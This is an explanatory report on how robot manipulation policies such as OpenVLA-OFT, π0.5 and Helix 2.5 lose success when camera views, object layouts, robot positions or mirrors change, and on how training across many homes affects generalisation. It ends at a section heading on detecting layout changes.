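| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average loss, ten models |
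|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94% | |
| Camera viewpoint | 60% | 16% | 62 points |
| Starting position of the arm | 37% | 7% | 60 points |
| Noise or blur in the image | 77% | 79% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 77% | 70% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 86% | 80% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 82% | 61% | 25 points |
| Background | 92% | 79% | 23 points |

π0 still succeeded in 70% of attempts when the layout changed, although it had scored close to zero in LIBERO-PRO's position test. One reason for the gap is that the layout category combines two changes, adding unfamiliar objects and moving the target, which is the object the robot has to pick up. The moves also preserve the relations the instruction depends on, so a bowl next to the cookie box stays next to it. When the developers separated the two changes, π0 and four other models lost little from the added objects and much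 more from the moved target. The 30-point average therefore understates the effect of moving the target.

The effect of a camera or layout change depends on how large the developers made it, so the figures don't show that camera changes are twice as harmful as layout changes. The developers moved the camera up to twice as far away, or around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, and there is no common scale for comparing a camera angle with the distance a mug is moved. Still, camera changes matter in a home even if nobody touches the camera, because a robot that drives around sees the counter from a slightly different angle each time it stops.

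A second camera on the wrist helps a robot cope with changes to its main camera. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60% of attempts after such a change, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded in 17%. The wrist camera made less difference after layout changes, where the success rate was 77% with it and 72% without it.

The developers then generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes and used them to train a version of OpenVLA-OFT further. Success with a changed camera view rose from 56% to 93%. Success with a changed layout rose only from 69% to 78%, and success with a different starting position for the arm rose only from 22% to 30%. A likely reason is that a program can redraw an old demonstration from another angle and keep the recorded actions, but a new position for the mug or the arm requires new actions.

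Several things often change together in a home, so the developers tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 attempts per pair. A robot that keeps 80% of its successes after either of two changes alone would keep 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% after both if the changes acted independently. OpenVLA-OFT consistently kept fewer of its successes than this rule predicts, so adding up or multiplying the losses from single changes overestimates how well a robot will do in a kitchen where the light, the camera angle and the objects have all changed.

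Newer models do better on this benchmark. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 84.6% for π0.5, compared with 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. The training method matters too. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) compares a model trained with a method for avoiding shortcuts with another model that has almost the same standard score (81.6% and 82.0%, respectively). Under visual changes, the first model averaged 69.1% and the second averaged 38.2%. The test changed only the scene's appearance, so it doesn't show how well either model handles moved objects.

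### Adding one change to another

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LIBERO-X*, criticise the LIBERO-Plus training set for reusing the movements of the original LIBERO demonstrations. For their own benchmark, people steered the simulated arm with a virtual-reality headset and recorded 2,520 new demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes. Each scene has six tasks on average, so a policy cannot tell from the scene alone which task to do. The test has five levels, each of which keeps the earlier changes and adds another:

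| Level | Added change | π0.5 | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in position | 65% | 39% |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 53% | 30% |
| 3 | Objects trade places, and extra objects appear | 36% | 17% |
| 4 | Different colours, textures and sizes, and unfamiliar objects | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18% | 8% |

The largest drop, 12.7 points on average, came at level 3, when the objects were rearranged. A model that already fails most of the time has fewer points to lose, so the share of remaining successes lost at each step is a fairer comparison. The steps to levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 removed about 25%, 43%, 32% and 28% of remaining successes. Rearranging the objects was still the most harmful step, but the order of the levels may have affected this, since nobody tested unfamiliar objects in an otherwise unchanged scene.

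Even the level 1 scores are low, probably for reasons that have little to do with layout. The training set has about four demonstrations per task, compared with fifty in LIBERO. An attempt also counted as a failure if it took more than 1.1 times as long as the average human demonstration, and scores rose when Wang and colleagues allowed more time.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 29% of attempts at level 1 after training on the new demonstrations, but in only 0.9% after training on the much larger LIBERO-Plus set. Wang and colleagues conclude that variety of movement matters more than the number of demonstrations. Their conclusion fits the real-robot experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which four layouts were far better than one. However, the model trained on LIBERO-Plus had presumably also not practised the new tasks in the new scenes, so this comparison alone doesn't establish the cause.

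A test that moves objects is hard to interpret without knowing where the objects stood in training. Moving a mug 10 cm tests very little if its position already varied by 20 cm in training. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark with explicit assumptions about the distributions. Its three tiers cover situations from the training distribution, new combinations and new domains. The best model, π0.5, scored 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference.

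### Moving the robot instead of the counter

A robot that drives to a counter won't stop in exactly the same place every time. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters in simulated kitchens in *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026). They randomly varied the robot's starting position, with a standard deviation of 2, 5 or 10 cm, and its heading, with a standard deviation of 2, 5 or 10 degrees.

Starting the robot's base in a different position affects the arm much as moving the counter would, because the arm's movements depend on where objects are relative to the base. If the base starts 10 cm further to the left, the sink and every bowl are 10 cm further to the right of the arm. A turn can matter more than a shift, because if the base turns by 10 degrees, an object 80 cm away ends up about 14 cm to the side of its expected position. The comparison is imperfect, since moving the base shifts the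 whole kitchen relative to the arm, whereas moving a table leaves the sink where it was.

Wang and colleagues ran paired tests, which compare two rollouts that are identical except for one deliberate change. For each of four tasks, such as rinsing a sink or washing lettuce, they ran 20 starting situations once without a change and 12 times with one, for a total of 1,040 rollouts. The policy, GR00T N1.5, uses random numbers to generate its movements, so both rollouts in a pair used the same random seed. Otherwise the robot might succeed in one and fail in the other by chance.

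These are the results for the displaced robot, from 80 pairs at each size:

| Displacement (standard deviation) | Success rate | Loss | Successes that became failures | Failures that became successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | | | |
| 2 cm and 2 degrees | 66.3% | 7.5 points | 14 | 8 |
| 5 cm and 5 degrees | 58.8% | 15.0 points | 19 | 7 |
| 10 cm and 10 degrees | 47.5% | 26.3 points | 24 | 3 |

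The loss is the difference between the last two columns, divided by 80. The loss at the smallest displacement could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero, but the larger losses are less likely to be. Losses also varied by task. As the displacement grew, performance fell by 25, 40 and 55 points on rinsing the sink, and by 5, 20 and 5 points on pre-soaking a pan.

The eight failures became successes because a slightly different start leads to a slightly different movement, which occasionally happens to work, not because the robot works better when it is out of place. An average can therefore hide many changed outcomes. When Wang and colleagues turned the main camera by up to 2 degrees, the success rate stayed the same, but 8 of the 80 pairs had different outcomes: four successes became failures and four failures became successes. An owner might see the robot fail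 at a job it managed the day before, even though it is no less reliable overall.

Most of the new failures also came after the robot had completed part of the task, so in a real kitchen it could leave a job half-finished. With the largest displacement, two thirds of the robots that failed but would otherwise have succeeded had completed at least the first step.

The 73.8% overstates how well the policy works in an unchanged kitchen. Wang and colleagues tried 16 tasks and kept only the four on which the policy succeeded in at least 12 of 20 attempts, because success rates that are already low can't fall much further. Across all 16 tasks, the average success rate was about 40%, and the robot never fetched toasted bread or set up a cutting station. Two other policies, SmolVLA and a version of π0, succeeded in one and two of 40 attempts, respectively, so the results cover only one policy.

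The selection may also have exaggerated the losses slightly. The four tasks had 59 successes in 80 attempts during selection, the same number as in the baseline, so the two are apparently the same set of rollouts. If some tasks passed partly by luck, their success rate would tend to fall a little in any new rollouts, even without a displacement.

### Changes while the arm is moving

In all these tests, the scene changed before the robot started. During a task, the robot may carry out several actions from each chunk before the policy receives new images. If somebody takes the mug partway through these actions, the robot will still carry out the rest, which the policy chose for the earlier scene.

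If the change is equally likely to come at any point in the cycle, the robot carries out an average of (Q − 1)/2 stale actions, or 7.5 when Q = 16. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured averages of 7.2 and 7.5 for two policies with Q = 16, and 2.0 for π0.5 with Q = 5. At 20 actions a second, seven stale actions last about a third of a second.

Their benchmark has 8,000 pairs of rollouts, based on scenes from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO. In the first rollout of each pair, nothing changes along the way. The second repeats exactly the same actions until the gripper comes close to an object, and then one thing changes and stays changed. All 14 policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The losses depended heavily on what changed:

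| Change during the task | Average loss | Range over 14 policies |
|---|---|---|
| The target moves | 40 points | 24 to 53 |
| Noise and a blocked area appear in the image | 30 points | 17 to 68 |
| The destination moves, e.g. the plate for a bowl | 28 points | 14 to 52 |
| The camera shifts | 26 points | −1 to 56 |
| Five irrelevant objects appear | 12 points | 4 to 26 |
| An obstacle appears near the target | 5 points | 2 to 8 |
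| The colours change | 4 points | 0 to 24 |
| The light changes | 1 point | −1 to 8 |

Moving the target caused the largest loss for 11 of the 14 policies. The small loss from an obstacle may hide collisions, because the benchmark records only whether the robot completes the task. A robot that knocks the obstacle over and then picks up the target still counts as successful.

SmolVLA had the smallest overall drop in success rate, 11.0 points, but it succeeded in only 26% of rollouts without a scene change and lost more than half of those successes. MolmoAct2 dropped 13.4 points from a starting rate of 80%, losing about a fifth of its successes. The share of successes lost and the success rate after the change are therefore better measures than the drop in points. MolmoAct2 and π0.5 had the highest success rates after the change, at 67% and 66%.

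Five of the policies were world-action models, which learn to predict future images or states as well as actions. They were neither consistently better nor consistently worse than the VLA models, although it would be reasonable to expect a model that makes such predictions to detect when the scene departs from them. The policies also differed in size and training, so this doesn't show that prediction is useless.

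### Looking more often

Taking images more often should help the robot respond to a change, because fewer of its actions are based on an outdated image. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four policies on 800 of the pairs. At every setting, success was still 11 to 23 points lower with a change than without one.

One policy, X-VLA, performed much worse when it received new images more often. With 16 actions between images, it succeeded in 60% of rollouts without a scene change and 39% with one. With only two actions between images, it succeeded in 22% and 11%. The gap narrowed only because the robot now failed most of the time even without a change. π0.5 also did slightly better with less frequent images. Perhaps a policy that keeps starting a new chunk switches between slightly different movements and completes none of them. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and for X-VLA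 they changed the length of the predicted chunk along with the number of actions between images.

Stale actions are only part of the problem. In nearly all the rollouts in which the change occurred, the policy received at least one new set of images afterwards. If a policy has learned to reach for the place where the milk usually stands, new images won't redirect it, however often it receives them.

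Zhang and colleagues also compared a change during the task with the same change at the start, using 1,000 camera shifts and three policies:

| Policy | No shift | Shift at the start | Shift during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68% | 1% | 12% |
| π0.5 | 80% | 51% | 55% |
| HiMem-WAM | 73% | 69% | 73% |

Shifting the camera late in the task reduced performance less than shifting it before the start, presumably because the arm had already made progress with a familiar view. When the camera shifted before the start, X-VLA often never got near the target. This may not hold for a moved mug, since moving the mug late can also undo the arm's progress.

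The later shift was less harmful on average, but in 84 cases a policy succeeded without a shift and with a shift at the start, then failed when the shift came during the task. In 13 of these, the robot carried out no stale actions. So a policy can fail after a sudden change even if it gets new images immediately and can handle the changed view when it is there from the start.

Some of the losses are easier to reduce. When noise corrupted the images, a program that cleaned them before they reached X-VLA raised the model's success rate from 41% to 48% without retraining. Such a program cannot help when the image is clear but the mug has moved.

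### A mirror beside the table

In the early 1990s the robot Polly braked for reflections in shiny floor tiles, and current policies also have trouble with reflections. In November 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues added mirrors to simulated tabletop tasks for *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*. They tested five policies with one upright mirror, with two, and with a mirrored tabletop. Without mirrors, the policies succeeded in 61% to 73% of attempts. Their success rates fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points when averaged over the three mirror settings.

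A mirror could cause failures in two ways, because the robot can mistake a reflection for an object and can also bump into the glass. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues repeated the upright settings for two policies with plain panels of the same size and position. They report how many matched attempts failed only with the mirror and how many failed only with the panel. From these counts it is possible to work out the success rates with the panels:

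| Setting | WALL-OSS | Awomo-0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 68% | 61% |
| One plain panel | 26% | 23% |
| One mirror | 22% | 16% |
| Two plain panels | 34% | 39% |
| Two mirrors | 15% | 7% |
| Mirrored tabletop | 25% | 10% |

A single plain panel caused most of the performance loss seen with a single mirror. WALL-OSS lost about 42 points when the panel was added and only another 4 when the panel was reflective. Reflections mattered much more with two mirrors, adding 19 points to the loss for WALL-OSS and 33 for Awomo-0.5. For a home robot, the plain panel may be the more worrying result, because people often put large, flat objects next to a worktop, such as a tray leaning against the wall, but rarely put mirrors there.

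It isn't clear why the plain panel lowered performance so much. It may have blocked the arm or made the scene look unfamiliar. Collisions don't explain all the mirror-specific failures, since in at least half of them the robot touched neither the mirror nor the matching panel.

The mirrored tabletop added no obstacle, but the success rate of a policy called VPP2 across three grasping tasks fell from 98% to 4%. In 96% of attempts on the mirrored tabletop, the robot closed its gripper and lifted it with no object inside, which it had never done on the ordinary table. In the recordings, Liu and colleagues saw the robot sometimes reach for a reflected object and sometimes misjudge the position of the real one. They did not test an unfamiliar tabletop without reflections, so part of the drop may come from the surface being new.

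GPT-6 Astra had the smallest drop, 10.8 points. It controlled the arm by choosing motion tools and checking the result. Its success rate fell only from 65% to 63% with one mirror, but to 48% on the mirrored tabletop. It touched the mirrors more often than any other policy, in 85% of attempts when there were two. In a separate test, it succeeded in all 15 attempts at pushing a T-shaped block away from its own reflection, often changing direction after touching the mirror. Correcting mistakes was apparently more useful here than avoiding contact, though an owner may not want a robot to keep bumping into mirrors at home.

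Liu and colleagues also tested two policies on a real robot arm, with 40 attempts in each setting. π0.5 succeeded in 78% of attempts without a mirror, 53% with an upright mirror and 28% on a mirrored tabletop. The other policy, FastWAM, succeeded in 60%, 30% and 10%. Each policy stacked blocks in eight of ten attempts on an ordinary table and in none on the mirrored one.

### From simulated tables to real rooms

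The real arm's results point in the same direction as the simulated ones, but such checks are rare. Every result from LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-X, RoboCasa-Shift and LIBERO-MAX comes from a simulator. This is an advantage for some purposes, because a simulator can restore a scene exactly, including the arm's movements, and then change one thing. Nobody can do that in a real kitchen. The LIBERO-MAX comparison also took 224,000 rollouts. At one minute each, a single real robot would need more than five months of continuous work, not counting the time to reset the table.

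Simulated tests are good at showing what a policy depends on. If a policy succeeds in a simulator but fails when only the mug has moved, the mug's position must be the cause. A real kitchen would add difficulties, such as slippery cups and cluttered drawers, but the policy would still depend on where the mug is.

Predicting the loss in a particular home is harder, partly because nobody has measured how often each change happens there. The expected loss after a change is

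w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

where wᵢ is the share of changes that are of type i, and Lᵢ is the loss from that type. LIBERO-MAX gives its eight types equal weight, which produces an average loss of about 18 points. Suppose that in some home half of the changes affect only the light, a quarter affect only the colours, and in the remaining quarter somebody moves the target. With the average losses for those types, the result is about 12 points. If every change were a moved target, it would be 40. The same policies could therefore seem fairly robust in one home and unreliable in another.

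The simulated changes can also be unrealistic. In LIBERO-MAX an object jumps instantly to its new place, whereas a robot in a home might see a hand reach for it. Zhang and colleagues checked automatically that moved objects were visible, supported and within the workspace, but they had not finished checking manually that the robot could still complete every task, so some failures may be unavoidable. They also did not measure collisions or other safety problems, so a rollout counted as successful may still have been unsafe.

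The test scenes are also small. LIBERO's arm works at a table or counter, and even RoboCasa-Shift leaves the kitchen unchanged and moves the robot by only a few centimetres. None of these tests blocks the robot's route with a sofa or puts the mug in another room, so a robot could do well in all of them and still fail to reach the table.

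## Training in many different homes

In the mug robot's fifty demonstrations, ignoring the image added only 0.25 cm² to the mean squared error. If the demonstrators had put the mug anywhere along 60 cm of counter, ignoring the image would have added the variance of the mug's position, 60²/12 = 300 cm², and training would have strongly favoured finding the mug in the image.

Varying the home works less directly. Suppose a policy predicts the mug's position x from some feature z of what the robot sees. The lowest mean squared error it can reach is

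E[Var(x | z)]

which is the variance left in x once z is known, averaged over the training data. Imagine two kitchens. In the first, the mug stands about 20 cm to the left of the robot's midline, and in the second about 20 cm to the right, varying by half a centimetre as before. A policy that uses nothing from the image has an error of about 400 cm². But if z is the colour of the tiles, which differs between the two kitchens, the error falls to 0.25. The second kitchen forces the policy to use the image, but looking at the tiles is enough.

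To locate the mug from the tiles, a policy trained in a hundred kitchens would have to link each kitchen's tiles to the mug's position there. A network with billions of parameters can store that many links. However, each link helps in only one kitchen, while a rule for finding mugs helps in all of them, so training is more likely to produce the rule. Demonstrators also have to move the mug within each kitchen so that the tiles don't predict its position.

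The same reasoning applies to furniture. If the bed stands against a different wall in every home, no single path leads to the pillow, but a policy can still memorize which path goes with which wallpaper, as Srivastava and colleagues' simulated agents may have done. That doesn't help in a home outside the training data. Developers therefore test in unseen homes, where a policy needs to have learned something that applies across homes.

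### More environments or more demonstrations

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how quickly variety pays off. They defined a gap Y as 1 minus the policy's normalised score in new situations, and fitted the formula

Y = β · X^α

where X is the number of training environments, and β and α are constants. A power law of this kind described the results approximately for environments, for objects, and for pairs of the two. When Lin and colleagues kept the environments and objects the same and only added demonstrations, they found no clear power law. Recording the same kitchen again is therefore a poor substitute for visiting another one.

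Suppose α is −0.5 and the gap is 0.4 after training in 25 homes. The gap falls to 0.2 with 100 homes and to 0.1 with 400. The first halving takes 75 more homes and the second takes 300.

This may be too optimistic, because the formula lets the gap shrink towards zero. Some failures, such as dropping a slippery cup, may have little to do with how many kitchens the robot has seen. If such failures contribute a constant 0.1 to the gap, the gap would be 0.25 with 100 homes and 0.175 with 400. Lin and colleagues considered adding such a floor to the formula, but their six data points were too few to justify a third constant. Their formula is more useful for deciding what to collect next than for predicting how good a robot will eventually become.

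### π0.5 in homes it had not seen

Six months later, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, applied the idea to cleaning whole rooms. The robot had two arms on a wheeled base. The policy controlled the arms and wheels from camera images, with no separate program to plan routes or detect collisions.

About 400 hours of the training data came from such robots doing chores in about 100 homes. This was a small part of the mix. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources:

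- robot arms fixed to a surface in other homes, which were lighter and so could visit a wider range of places
- many types of robot in laboratories
- captioned images and questions about images from the web
- written labels for the next step of a task, such as "pick up the pillow"

In the second phase, Black and colleagues dropped the laboratory data and added examples in which a person talked the robot through a chore. The finished model first outputs the next step as text, then produces an action chunk for it.

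Black and colleagues tested the robot in three real homes that were not in the training data. Its tasks were to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task in each setting. They report that it succeeded consistently, but their score is roughly the share of steps completed. A robot that puts half the dishes in the sink scores about 50%, but its success rate would be zero if only completed tasks counted.

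To test how the number of homes affected performance, the researchers trained versions of the model with mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. They used the same number of distinct training examples for every version, so the versions trained on more locations had more varied data but not more of it. Performance generally improved with the number of locations. All the versions had already trained on data from other robots, including the arms in other homes, so the count of 104 understates the variety in their training.

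Black and colleagues also trained a model on data from the test rooms, along with the other sources. The version trained on 104 locations performed about as well without having seen those rooms. Two more models learned only from mobile robot data, one from the test rooms and the other from the 104 locations. Both did significantly worse, so data from the test rooms did not make up for the lack of the other sources.

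The company's summary, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), gives figures for a test in which the robot had to move named objects to their proper place:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The data from fixed arms made the largest difference. This helps developers because a light arm is easier to carry into a home than a whole robot. (For *RDT2*, another general-purpose robot model, people collected more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a hand-held device and no robot.) But leaving out the fixed arms reduces both the amount of data and the number of homes, so the drop doesn't measure the value of variety alone. The experiment with 3 to 104 locations is better evidence of that value.

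Even with the full mix, the robot had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. Black and colleagues say that more memory would help with tasks that span several rooms or require remembering where objects are stored.

Early variety also gives limited protection against narrow training later, since π0.5 failed most of LIBERO-PRO's position tests after further training on LIBERO.

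### Habits in the training data

Demonstrations from many different homes can still show the same behavior. If every demonstrator moves food from the fridge to the microwave, a policy can fit the data from any number of kitchens without learning to do the reverse. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues write that a model often ignores its instruction when the robot always did the same thing in a given scene.

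π0.7, a 2026 successor to π0.5, was tested on tasks that reversed what its training data contained. In one, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge. In another, it had to put rubbish in the bin for dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin. π0.7 did clearly better than π0.5 and the intermediate model π0.6. For the microwave task, it needed help from a second model that generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The second model starts from the current camera images, so its pictures show the actual fridge and microwave in their current positions, which an instruction in words may not describe.

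Ai and colleagues also gave the robot 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. π0.7 again followed more of the instructions than the two older models. The three models differ in several ways, including their data and the extra information in their prompts, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of π0.7's advantage came from variety in training.

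In a more controlled experiment, one version of a model was trained without the fifth of the data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first version did much worse on short tasks that neither had practised, although both had the same amount of data. This supports the case for variety, but the experiment tested variety in tasks, which teaches a robot different things from variety in homes.

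Ai and colleagues found that adding slower and clumsier laundry demonstrations could also make a robot worse if the demonstrations weren't labelled. With labels for speed and quality, the robot kept improving. Recordings from many homes will differ in skill as well as layout, so developers need some way to mark which recordings the robot should imitate.

### Scanned and simulated houses

Sending robots or people into hundreds of homes is slow, and reusing scans or simulated houses is cheaper. Sunday Robotics trains on 3D scans of more than 500 homes. Each scan captures a real arrangement of furniture, but only as it was on the day of the scan. Unless someone rearranges the furniture in software, a robot trained on these scans sees differences between homes but no changes within a home.

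In a simulator, a developer can rearrange the same room any number of times, most simply by putting the furniture in random places. In *SceneBloom*, Liu, Qin and Wan (2026) compared random and realistic arrangements for training a robot to search for objects. For the realistic version, an image generator drew plausible groups of furniture, such as chairs around a table, and a program rebuilt them as 3D rooms without overlaps. For the random version, they kept the rooms and furniture but gave every object on the floor a random position and direction. For a third version, a language model wrote out the coordinates.

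The robot already had software for mapping, so it only had to learn where to search next. Liu and colleagues trained this part from scratch and tested it on 1,000 searches in scans of 36 other real homes. Without any training, the robot succeeded in 29.7% of searches. These are the success rates after training:

| Training houses | 40 houses | 80 houses | 120 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 33.7% | 32.5% | 32.9% |
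| Random furniture | 32.5% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| Furniture placed by a language model | 34.0% | 34.1% | 34.4% |
| Realistic furniture | 34.7% | 35.6% | 35.6% |

Training on the realistic houses gave the best results at every set size, but only by one to three points. Tripling the number of houses added about one point and did not improve results on the real scans. This differs from the results for π0.5, perhaps because training time was the same for every set, or because choosing where to search depends less on variety than handling unfamiliar objects does.

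Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of the realistic houses to how the furniture is organised. That is plausible, since a robot can learn to look for chairs near a table only if chairs are near tables in the training houses. But randomly placed furniture also blocks off parts of the floor. In the 80-house sets, the largest connected area covered 98.4% of the walkable floor in the realistic houses and 86.7% in the random ones, so the robot often practised in only part of a house. A fairer test would place furniture at random while keeping the floor connected.

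When they instead trained an existing search policy a little further, the furniture arrangement hardly mattered for familiar types of target. Success in new simulated rooms rose from 73.7% to 74.9% after training with random arrangements and 74.6% with realistic ones. For unfamiliar types of target in real scans, success was 48.2% with random arrangements and 48.6% with realistic ones, a difference too small to mean much. Adding tall wardrobes that blocked the view raised these figures to 48.3% and 49.5%.

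Randomizing object positions during training suits some components better than others. A policy that controls an arm should not depend on mugs being left of the sink, and scattering the mugs makes this less likely. A search policy should use the fact that pillows are usually on beds, which holds in nearly every home, and scattering the pillows would remove that pattern from the training data. Ideally, developers would vary only the things that differ between homes, but they would first have to decide which things those are.

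### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

Human video is another source of variety, since people already film themselves in many homes. Figure, a Californian humanoid robot company, relied on such video for Helix 2.5, a model it tested in homes in September 2026.

Figure's earlier system, Helix 02, depended on data from the places where the robot would later work, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, working for four minutes without help. The technology site The Decoder counted 61 actions in a row, but noted that Figure gave no error rate and that it was unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen layout.

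For Helix 2.5, Figure first trained a network on Index, its dataset of human behaviour. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, writes that people record everyday activities for Index with a phone app and wearable cameras. Figure then used data from other places to train three copies of the network, one to tidy a living room, one to fold towels and one to make a bed. Helix 2.5 needed half as much of this chore-specific data as Helix 02, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

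Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the trial. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, is the most detailed account of the trial's rules from outside the company. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. It set aside the toys, towels and bedding in advance, and an AI model and then a person checked that none of them appeared in the data for the chores. The robot used the sofas, beds and tables already in each home.

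Before each attempt, people scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, dropped the towels in a heap or messed up the bed. The robot then had to finish the whole chore:

- **Living room:** put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy.
- **Towels:** fold four towels and put them in a basket, with a limit of three minutes per towel.
- **Bed:** bring two pillows and both top corners of the duvet to the head of the bed and spread the duvet flat, with a limit of one minute for each pillow and each side.

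There was no partial credit, and if a person had to step in for safety, the attempt counted as a failure. Figure ran the same trial with a network of the same design that had learned the chores from the same data but had not trained on Index:

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
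| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

PyTorchKR points out that Figure's text gives the overall rate without Index as 9%, although the counts work out at 8.3%.

Zero-shot here means that the robot did familiar chores in new homes with new objects. It did not have to work out which chore a room needed, because each chore had its own copy of the network. The chores also required little knowledge of the household. A bed is easy to see, and every toy went into the same basket, whereas putting away the shopping would require finding out where a family keeps its rice.

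The robot may have been most reliable with toys and still scored lowest on them because there were so many. If it succeeds with each item independently with probability p, it completes a chore with n items with probability pⁿ. A rate of 40% for 14 toys then corresponds to p = 0.94, since 0.94¹⁴ is about 0.4. The rates of 62% for four towels and 67% for the four parts of the bed correspond to 0.89 and 0.91. The same calculation gives 0.81 per toy without Index, so a modest improvement on each toy can produce an eightfold increase in tidy living rooms.

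The results for π0.5 and Helix 2.5 are hard to compare because scores depend on what experimenters count. A robot that picks up 94% of the toys scores about 94% if they count the share of steps completed, but 40% if they count finished rooms.

The comparison is good evidence that training on Index helped, because nothing else differed. It is weaker evidence that variety helped, because Index added an enormous amount of data as well as many homes, and Figure's trial doesn't include a network trained on the same amount of video from only a few homes. The network without Index is also a weak baseline, because it started from random weights, whereas π0.5 and many other policies, including Helix 02, started from a model that had already learned from images and text.

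### What 56% means for a household

A robot that succeeds at making the bed 67% of the time would fail a little more than twice a week if it tried every morning. If it attempted all three chores daily and the results were independent, it would complete all of them on about one day in six. To tidy all 14 toys 95% of the time, it would have to cut its failure rate per toy from about 6% to less than 0.4%.

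Some of the failures are probably minor, since an owner may not mind a toy left under the sofa or a robot that spends 70 seconds on a pillow. But the totals also include any attempts that a person stopped for safety, without separating them from harmless failures. For daily use, the number of safety stops matters more than the difference between 56% and 60%.

How the failures are spread across homes also matters. A success rate of 56% could mean that the robot succeeds about half the time in every home, or that it nearly always succeeds in some homes and nearly always fails in others. In the first case, a second attempt would raise the success rate to 1 − 0.44² = 81%, provided that the robot noticed the failure. In the second, trying again would achieve little, because the cause of the failure, such as a bed wedged into a corner, would still be there. Each chore was attempted 140 times, which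 is fewer than five attempts per home, so even a full breakdown by home would give only a rough success rate for each one.

The homes were rented and all in one region. Rented homes may contain fewer personal belongings than lived-in ones, and the test as described included no children or pets. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists children, pets, stairs, fragile objects and hot appliances among the things a household robot must handle safely. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports Figure's caution that it has not solved general humanoid robotics. According to the same article, a rival company, 1X, plans to deal with unreliable autonomy by letting owners of its NEO robot book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores, which means a stranger can see into their home.

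Still, 56% is a substantial result for homes the robot had never entered. With broad enough training, learned policies can do long chores among unfamiliar furniture, though not yet reliably enough to be left unattended. The LIBERO-PRO scores therefore do not show that learned policies can only repeat movements in a fixed layout.

### A new home and a rearranged one

A new home has different objects, furniture and starting positions, whereas moving a sofa changes only part of this. If a robot remembers nothing about the home, it is therefore reasonable to infer from its success in new homes that it will also succeed after a rearrangement. π0.7, for example, receives at most six earlier images from each camera, taken a second apart. Its input contains no record of where the sofa was yesterday, so it can't rely on the old position.

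A robot that works in a home for months needs to remember details of that home. It may keep a map, a list of where the mugs are, or changes to its network from practice in the kitchen. All of these help while the layout stays the same but can mislead the robot once it changes. If the mugs have been moved, the robot first goes to the old shelf, whereas in an unfamiliar home it would start searching straight away.

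Suppose a robot makes the bed successfully 67% of the time in any new home, and practice in one bedroom raises this to 90%. If the owner then moves the bed, the rate could fall to 40%, because the robot has learned to rely on the old position. The practice would still be worthwhile if the bed stayed in its old position more than 54% of the time. A trial in 30 new homes can measure the 67% rate but not the other two.

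Practising with many layouts in one home also doesn't guarantee that a robot will cope in another. A robot could train on fifty arrangements of one bedroom, handle a fifty-first well, and fail in the house next door because the bed has a different frame. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, training on four layouts of the same objects made a robot arm much better at handling new positions, but this doesn't show that it would cope with new homes.

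To measure the effect of a later change in layout, experimenters would have to run the robot in a home for a while, record its success rate, move the furniture and test it again. Figure's counts and the published π0.5 experiments don't include this comparison. Physical Intelligence posted videos of people interfering while π0.5 was working and says the policy can handle this, but gives no success rates for these cases.

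## Detecting a changed layout and adapting to it

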